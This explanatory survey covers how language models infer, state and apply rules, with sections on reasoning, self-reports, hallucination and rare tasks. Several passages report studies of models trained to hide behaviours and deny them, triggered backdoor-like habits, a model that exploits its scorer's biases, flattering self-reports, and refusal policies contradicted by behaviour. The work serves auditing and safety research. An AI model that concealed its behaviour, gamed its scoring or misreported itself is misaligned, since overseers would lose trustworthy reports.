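The comparison is not quite fair, since two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion weights and a third was a "mini" version. But OpenAI's much larger o3 showed the same weakness, and the reasoning texts contained recognisable mistakes. The most common was needless arithmetic, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. Models also generalised from too few moves and invented rules that the record did not support.

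Jin and colleagues describe how such mistakes accumulate with a simple equation. Let *e* be the distance between the model's current belief and the truth. After reasoning step *k*,

*eₖ* = (1 − *γₖαₖ*) *eₖ*₋₁ − *γₖεₖ*

where *γ* is how far the step moves the belief, *α* is how well the step addresses the actual problem (from −1 to 1), and *ε* is random error. With *γ* = 0.5, a well-aimed step (*α* = 1) halves the old error, and a misdirected one (*α* = −1) makes it half as large again. Every step also adds some noise. Under these assumptions the expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. The equation leaves out the possibility that a model goes back, checks a rule against the record and drops it, which is the main benefit one would hope to get from reasoning.

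As remedies, the researchers gave the models a template that asked them to list the pieces or cards, propose rules and verify them, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on several invented chess and dice rules rose by 20–40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the non-reasoning ones. Much of the weakness therefore came from how the models reasoned, and better reasoning could fix it.

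None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026, and a like-for-like test has become harder to run. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Many other models reason even when asked for only the answer. Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting direct answers to mathematics and logic questions. In the first, they asked for only the answer, and in the second, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model a few words later. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved Qwen4-Max's score by 2.7 points over the first method and 16.0 points over the second, because most of the model's answers under the first method contained reasoning.

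The choice of comparison also affects estimates of what a model learns from examples in its prompt. On school mathematics, showing models five questions with answers but no working lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models could answer as they liked, and raised it by 2.9 points when the researchers forced a short answer. The examples had taught the models to answer briefly, so they stopped working the problem out. In the grammar test, any hidden reasoning in the condition without chain of thought would make chain of thought look less harmful than it is.

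If reasoning generally weakened a model's reliance on learned associations, it should also weaken the associations that models acquire in pretraining. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations. A model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and labels each with one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia". The score is

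(share of career words labelled "Ben") + (share of family words labelled "Julia") − 1

so 1 means a complete stereotype, 0 means none and −1 means its reverse. Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.13 against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though these are two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

Apsel and Jones then ran the same task on words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near positive or negative words in text. For example, "cause" often appears with "damage" and "restore" with "peace". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model, so it does not suppress learned associations in general. More likely, reasoning lets some models apply the values their developers trained into them, which concern race and gender but not the words that appear near "cause".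 The researchers could not look inside the models to check this.

### Being given a rule or inferring it

A prompt can contain a rule, examples of it, or both. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two using school arithmetic with its rules altered in nine ways. In one version "+" means multiplication, and in another five is added to every result. In a third, the digits of every number are reversed, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1. The sum is 322, which is reversed to give the answer, 223. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions by coincidence.

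| Model | Rule stated, no examples | 512 examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

A sentence stating the rule helped most models more than 512 examples of it did. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly better with the examples. This is consistent with the results from the games, where models inferred rules much better once they checked them against the record. An altered sum also suits reasoning in words, because its rule is short and each example clearly tests it.

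Inferring a rule from few examples is hard partly because more than one rule fits them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave credit for any rule consistent with what the model had seen, GPT-5's accuracy after a single example rose by 59 percentage points, but the adjustment made almost no difference from 16 examples onwards. What the model learned in training is a larger obstacle. After eight examples, Qwen2.5 got 28.8% right when familiar symbols had swapped meanings, and 96.4% when the researchers replaced the symbols with arbitrary letters, as in "5 A 4". The new mapping was equally simple in both versions, but with the familiar symbols the model had to override what it had learned about "+". Even when given the rule, models sometimes returned to ordinary arithmetic.

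A model's ability to work out a rule can also differ from its ability to act on it. In Hero's Journey, a text game by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a warrior must defeat a guardian, and the weapon that works depends on the guardian's class and role. For example, the class may determine the weapon's size and the role its colour. In other versions, the hidden rule concerns extra steps and when to take them. The player reads accounts of earlier quests that together give enough evidence to work out the rule, then plays a new quest.

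The researchers scored action by how often a player succeeded and how quickly. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the player needed *t*, the efficiency is

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

With nine options, a player who succeeds on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25 and on the ninth 0. Separately, the researchers asked players to state the rule and had a language model grade the answers.

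Seven people, a small sample, outperformed the best of six models by 13% on acting in the game and by 30% on stating the rule. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 among the people and 0.54 among the models, some of which could not state the rule at all but still played fairly well. Zheng and colleagues traced part of this to copying. In one version, two models did best when they had read only some of the accounts, because those accounts mentioned so few weapons that picking one at random often worked.

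GPT-5.4 mini did better when it only had to name the right weapon or sequence of steps than when it had to carry out the quest. Qwen3.5 showed the same gap for weapons, but it did better on sequences of steps when it carried out the quest, because it could try things out in the game.

### Patterns that a model learns but does not use

A model can extract a pattern from its prompt and still fail to use it a few lines later. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words in a grid. Without telling the models about the grid, they showed them a long walk through it, one word at a time, always moving to a neighbouring word. As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words in four open-weight models became more alike, until distances between activations roughly matched distances on the grid.

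The researchers then tested whether the models could use this map. When a model continued the walk directly, it usually chose a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, accuracy fell sharply, although the map in its activations was just as good. A few tokens between the walk and the answer were enough to cause this drop.

In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a new rule, such as "give the word two steps below this one". The open models mostly failed, scoring about 40% on a small grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. This suggests that some of them could learn the rule from examples but mostly could not apply it to a grid they had to infer. Consistent with this, the models' activations reflected the grid less faithfully for words in the rule examples than for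 the same words during the walk.

Reasoning helped only partly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, which was enough to pass the lenient grading. These models were much more reliable when told the structure than when they had to infer it.

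### Which patterns suit which route

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, by Ku, Griffiths and Chan, compares learning in the weights and learning from the prompt to two kinds of biological adaptation. Genetic evolution suits features of the environment that stay the same for generations, while an individual's adjustments suit those that vary within a lifetime. Similarly, English grammar is worth storing in the weights because nearly every text uses it, while one user's preferred date format belongs in the prompt.

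Whether a pattern is better learned from the prompt or in the weights depends on its complexity as well as its stability. A pattern built from familiar parts, such as the colour and animal rule, needs only a few examples in the prompt or a one-sentence rule. The choice between *-ity* and *-ness* has too many exceptions to state easily in a sentence, but a model can learn it through weight updates on a great many mixed examples. Patterns that contradict what the model learned in training are hard to learn from examples alone, and for these a stated rule helps most.

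The weights also determine how well a model learns in context, but the evidence conflicts on whether training can make this ability general. Russin and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 tasks, and it gained a general ability to learn new category rules. O'Brien and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to infer altered arithmetic from examples, but the skill generally did not transfer to new alterations. After training on eight of the nine alterations, the model improved clearly on the ninth only when that was the simplest one, reversing the sign of the result. On swapped digits it got worse by 25.5 points. The results may differ because the 12,000 tasks were more varied, drawing their features from a pool of 200, whereas the arithmetic training repeated a handful of rules, which a model can memorise.

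Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* that in-context learning emerges when the training data have certain statistical properties and can weaken with further training. They analyse this with a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a prediction from the weights and one from the context. In-context learning and learning in the weights compete, but Singh (2025) reports in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that they also share parts of the same circuits. In that experiment, in-context learning emerged quickly only while a slower strategy that relies partly on the weights was developing alongside it.

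## Whether models can state what they have learned

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it correctly described the schoolbook method, but it had used a different one. Its explanation was a self-report, which is a model's statement about its own rules, knowledge or behaviour. If self-reports were reliable, a developer could find out what a model had learned by asking it, which takes much less work than testing thousands of cases. But a model may follow a pattern it cannot put into words, or state a rule and then break it.

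### Naming what the training data left out

Models can sometimes name a pattern that no training example states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between named cities and cities identified only by code names. "City 50337" stood for Paris, and one training example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The team used only named cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't just learn that City 50337 was close to Brussels. They also added noise to the distances so that the figures would not match any remembered from pretraining.

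After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the researchers asked it which city City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people eat there. The prompt contained no distances, and the model could not reason in writing before answering. It was still more likely to give the right answer than to give that same answer when asked about another code name.

The same method worked for other hidden quantities. Models trained only on single coin flips could state whether a coin was biased, which requires combining more than a hundred examples. Models trained on pairs such as 19 → 6 could write code for the function (here, divide by three and round down) and work out its inverse. Both kinds of model had been trained only to predict the next output.

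Fine-tuning on thousands of the examples worked better than putting up to 200 of them in the prompt, which essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. But fine-tuning was unreliable too. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, though GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared the two.

Models can also describe habits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to pick the riskier of two options, without labeling which option was risky. When asked about their predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the models answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also describes a follow-up in which GPT-4o learned to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option, and then reported those weights accurately without seeing its own choices.

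Models' descriptions of themselves can change along with their behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes models broadly harmful, and then on data that reverses the change. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model or the repaired versions rated themselves.

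### How one change can alter both choices and descriptions

A model might produce these reports by examining its own behaviour, but Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose something simpler. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, by training a small set of extra weights at a single layer. They then measured what the extra weights added to the model's activations at that layer. It was nearly the same direction every time, whether the model was reading a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect learned to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector:

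new activations = old activations + *v*

In the model trained to make safe choices, the words that *v* promoted most included "lowering", "cautious" and a Chinese word for "reduce". Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, with no other change to the model, and these produced similar self-descriptions.

They hypothesize that the model already represents a concept such as risk from pretraining, and that many of its circuits use this representation. Fine-tuning would then only have to strengthen it, which would lead the model both to pick the risky lottery and to call itself risk-seeking, without using any record of its choices. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that a single steering vector can reproduce the whole effect, and that the learned representations are specific to one domain, so they are not general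 self-knowledge.

The hypothesis may be too simple for the cities and functions. For the functions, training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced quite different vectors, which is surprising if each run finds the same existing concept. The vectors also had little similarity to the difference between the model's activations for a code name and for what it stands for.

If the hypothesis is right, self-report should work best for a trait that the model has a concept for and shows all the time, and less well for a behaviour that depends on a condition. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to act riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned to do this but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger, though Betley's team had more success on this task in earlier work.

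### Avoiding five ingredients without being able to list them

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested whether a model could state a rule it had been trained to follow. The rule banned garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar from recipes. Agarwal trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in two ways. In one, the model imitated 900 recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for example using olive oil instead of butter. In the other, it wrote its own recipes and received a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients it left out. Neither kind of training mentioned a ban.

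Agarwal then asked the model three questions about each of 100 new dishes: which ingredients it would use, which a professional chef would typically use, and which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid.

| Result | Untrained | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five banned ingredients | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Named at least one as something a chef would use | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
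| Banned ingredients listed as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The second row suggests what went wrong. Training made the model less likely to write "garlic" in any context, including when describing someone else's cooking, but the model has to write the word to list garlic among the ingredients it avoids. The reward penalised the five words wherever they appeared, and it did more damage than imitation.

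Agarwal tried two remedies. Adding 20 training examples in which the model named all five ingredients left the score at 0.16. The other remedy rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef, but the model then used them almost everywhere.

Few traditional recipes contain both soy sauce and heavy cream, so most dishes could not score five out of five. Even so, a model that had learned the ban as a rule it could state should have scored well above the untrained model's 0.48, and both trained models scored below it. This drop is not a loss of self-knowledge, because the untrained model had not learned any ban.

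However, when asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, a model correctly predicted whether each of the five would be missing from its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. The predictions may come from a model that had not learned the ban. The model left garlic out of only 19% of these recipes, whereas a model that had learned the ban left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time, and Agarwal does not say which version of the model wrote the recipes.

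### Why listing a rule differs from predicting a choice

There are good reasons to expect the two abilities to differ even without the recipe result. A model can predict whether it will use butter in an omelette by processing the request much as it would when writing the recipe, then reporting the outcome. To list its banned ingredients, it needs a summary of what it does across hundreds of dishes, which no single request requires. Its weights could therefore encode each tendency without encoding a list of them.

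In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own individual responses. They fine-tuned models to answer questions about their hypothetical output, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of a reply would be. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. To check whether the models were using more than the training data, they trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama 3.1's behaviour that they had given to Llama. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model.

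This is good evidence that a model can use information about its next response that an outsider lacks. But the models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with other tasks that involve self-knowledge.

Models find listing hard even when they are not describing themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93–0.96 at judging on one type of problem. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Claude 0.08 lower. Claude's gap was wider on numerical problems, and both models had a large gap on code. Perruchet and Pacteau's students showed a similar difference between recognising and recalling, as they recognised letter pairs better than they could describe a grammar.

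Agarwal's experiment shows that a model's failure to list a rule is weak evidence that the model does not follow it. The experiment used one small model and one set of five ingredients, so it cannot show how often training leaves a model unable to list its rules.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Conversely, a model can state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after Potemkin villages, the fake façades of legend. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then recognised that the line did not rhyme.

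Mancoridis and colleagues consider what a correct definition proves. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. A person who answers every keystone question correctly will also apply the concept correctly everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere.

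In the experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". They got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then measured

potemkin rate = wrong answers / all answers, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly

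For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, they doubled this figure so that a rate of 1 means chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example as a true or false instance | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate an instance that meets set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not qualify | 0.40 | 40% |

One objection is that people fail in this way too. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use what they have memorised. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, so nobody knows how much worse the models were than people who could define the concepts. The post's author still doubts that people would make mistakes 20–30% of the time. Mancoridis and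 colleagues reply to the objection with examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but selected examples can't establish an error rate.

Another test in the same paper does not depend on assumptions about people. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its text was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement with itself and 1 means agreement no better than chance, the average score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. Reasoning models may be much more consistent, though a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

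The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but the gap has not disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could identify a character's mental state and then use it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. The gap between the two ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points across models. It was largest for a Llama model that identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying it. Help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap, so some of the failures came from not using an ability that the model had.

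### Comparing stated policies with behaviour

A model can also state rules for its own conduct. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them test requests in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched the policies they had described.

Scores for how consistently models followed their stated refusal policies ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.3 to 0.80 for o4-mini, where 1 is perfect consistency. In most mismatches, a model claimed to refuse every request of some kind and then complied with one. Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly said that phrasing made no difference, but their refusal rates fell by 37 and 52 percentage points on reworded requests. For 29% of the categories, o4-mini stated no usable policy, sometimes because it declined to describe one.

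In these figures, a model that refuses more often scores higher whatever its stated policy, because every type of policy Mittal distinguished implied refusing the clearly harmful requests, and every mismatch occurred on those requests. This may explain much of o4-mini's lead. The questions also required precise, testable criteria, which may have pushed models towards absolute statements. For example, DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked. Here the stated policy seems to be the mistake, not the behaviour.

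### What a self-report is worth to an auditor

A self-report helps an auditor only if it contains something specific to the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether self-reports do, using nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured, for each school subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The researchers asked models to predict such rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

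| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

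The models seem to have learned how AI assistants usually behave, not how they behave themselves. The largest models were not detectably better than small ones at reporting their own behaviour. When asked about "you", models did report rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not reassure anyone.

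This is compatible with the finding that some models called themselves risk-seeking. Fine-tuning had given those models one strong, unusual trait, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models how their behaviour varied between situations. It is also compatible with the results of Binder and colleagues, who asked about single responses. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one response is present in the computation that produces it, while a rate across many situations exists only in the weights as a whole. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict some of it but also changed it, so the trained models were partly describing how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

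Auditors can also train models to better report what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave many copies of a model known habits, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one set of extra weights to make each copy describe its habit when asked. Copies of Qwen3 in three sizes described their habits less than 10% of the time without these weights, and the rate reached 77.3% in the largest size with them.

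The researchers then gave the method to an AI investigator examining 56 models that had hidden habits and were trained not to confess them. The investigator identified the habit 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. But the reports could miss the reason for a behaviour. One model had learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of the system that scored it. With the method, it reported 16 of them but never stated that it was trying to get high scores. Other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. They often reported complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

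Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that on some models the method missed the hidden behaviour and reported a wrong one more than 95% of the time. They instead trained a separate reporter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. These reporters detected all seven implanted behaviours and made roughly half as many false reports. For most of these behaviours, though, a report could count as correct without naming the condition that triggers it. For example, "I switch to French" did not have to mention the trigger word.

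An auditor can therefore use a self-report to decide what to test, but should not accept it in place of a test. An ordinary model's admission of a fault deserves more attention than its denial, because its self-reports tend to be flattering. A model trained to report on itself may even admit to faults it does not have. In either case, the auditor has to vary the inputs and observe the model to find out when the behaviour occurs.

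## Effects on accuracy: rare facts, guessing and sensitivity to wording

A model's account of itself is a poor guide to what it has learned, so developers have to measure its answers. Models now answer mathematics problems very well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The company's previous model scored 83.0%.

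Astra also helped to prove new theorems about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result on close primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

A system can learn to do hard formal work without being given written rules, as Astra did with number theory. Mathematics has an advantage over many subjects, because a model can work out an answer it has never read. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts "systematic" if their truth follows from rules and "arbitrary" if a learner can get them only from observation.

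Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of an error that reasoning can correct and one that it cannot, because the model never learned the fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and counted one. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

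### Facts seen only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, like those three dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even when every sentence in the training text is true.

A tiny corpus might contain ten statements about birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two private individuals. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are then about someone the corpus mentions only once. Alan Turing's estimate uses this share as the chance that the next statement will be about someone who isn't in the corpus. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions, about a fifth of their questions will be about people missing from the corpus. The statements in the corpus give dates, so a model that reproduces its statistics will answer these questions with a date too. It has no information favoring any of the 365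 dates, so it will nearly always be wrong.

The formal result covers a model trained on *N* examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that concern a question answered only once in the text, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *δ* measures miscalibration. If *s* is 0.20 and *N* is one million examples, the other terms subtract about 0.005 and 0.118, so the guaranteed error rate is about 8% minus *δ*. With 100 million examples, it is about 18% minus *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with that many examples, some calibrated model has an error rate within a fraction of a percentage point of 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

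The model gives some answers a probability above 1/*E*, and *δ* is the gap between how often those answers occur in the text and how often the model produces them. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small because the slope of the loss with respect to scaling all these answers' probabilities together is exactly *δ* in size. If the model produced them too often, training could reduce the loss by scaling their probabilities down.

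A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. But if the training text gives a date nine times out of ten, that model has a *δ* of 0.9, and next-word training would push it away from that answer. The result therefore applies to models that match the statistics of their training text, and it does not make hallucination inevitable for every system.

The proof also assumes that right answers are random and unrelated, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about the same things the text covers. Real text has mistakes and many ways to state a fact, which should make model errors more common. But many real facts are partly predictable, as when a surname gives some clue to nationality. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the original version of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*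 (2023), guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless a further assumption about the probabilities holds.

In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that models hallucinated more when more of the training facts appeared only once, as the theory predicts. But the size of the effect varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The theory is more useful for predicting which kinds of fact models will get wrong than for predicting how often.

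A database makes different errors. If it has no row for Adam Kalai, a search returns nothing. It gives a false birthday only when somebody entered a false one or when two people share a name, and whoever finds the bad row can correct it. Kalai and colleagues mention a system that never hallucinates, made of a question-answer database and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to anything else. That system can't do most of what people use language models for.

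### Why tests reward a guess

Fine-tuning after pretraining could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala observed in 2023 that developers were already reducing hallucination this way, though it made models somewhat less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how researchers score models.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. On the remaining 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. Ordinary scoring gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so the guesser scores 64 and the other model scores 60. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

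Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guesser falls to 28 while the cautious model keeps its 60. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

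The researchers have shown by arithmetic that the usual tests reward guessing. It is less certain that these tests are why models still guess, because the researchers did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare them.

### How often models guess now

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. One of them comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and defines its hallucination rate as

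incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it failed to answer correctly, not by the total number of questions. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a rate of 50% means that it answers 10% of all questions wrongly.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models learned by predicting text, so the pretraining objective is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Later training is the more likely cause, which would mean that developers can largely choose how readily their models guess. Gemini's 4% rate does not contradict the bound from Kalai and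 colleagues, which applies to a model before fine-tuning.

Guessing is also a separate problem from ignorance. Claude gets the most questions right and still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest, while for LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, that rate is 8%. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have the best possible rate, 0%. The rate also does not count the correct answers lost by declining, so a model that declines a question it would have got right scores better than one that attempts it and fails.

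Models' knowledge has improved a great deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones. The score of 67 comes from a harder version of the test, from which the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable, so GPT-6 Astra's 4.2% on OpenAI's internal benchmark can't be compared with Gemini's 4% on a different test. The 4.2% figure appeared in the first published versions of OpenAI's launch announcement. Fortune (2026) found that later the same day the figure was 2%, and the previous model's figure had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%.

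### Common tasks and rare ones

Frequency affects methods as well as facts. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". A program decodes a message by subtracting the shift from each letter's position, wrapping round at the start of the alphabet. The program works equally well for all 25 shifts.

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt gave the size of the shift and an example, but the models had more than negligible accuracy only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13. These are the most common shifts on the internet. According to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, and tutorials often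 use 1 and 3. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty cannot explain the result. GPT-4 also decoded more messages when the answer was a likely sentence (51%) than when it was an unlikely one (13%).

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation. They analysed a simplified network with a limited number of slots for features, which are the patterns it can represent. The network keeps the features with the highest utility:

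utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and each task's features reduce its error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Weighted by the tasks' shares of the data, the common task's features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four slots uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network with five slots also learns the rare task's best feature.

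The researchers then withheld a rare task for long stretches of training and brought it back in a single batch. Small networks learned a little of the task each time but lost it as updates for the common tasks resumed, while large networks retained what they had learned and built on it. Similarly, when the team inserted invented tasks into the pretraining of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Larger models should therefore be less affected by rarity, though some things will always be too rare for a given model to learn.

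*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found a similar pattern when it repeated the cipher experiment on OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. o1 often did better than earlier models, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning for the unlikely messages.

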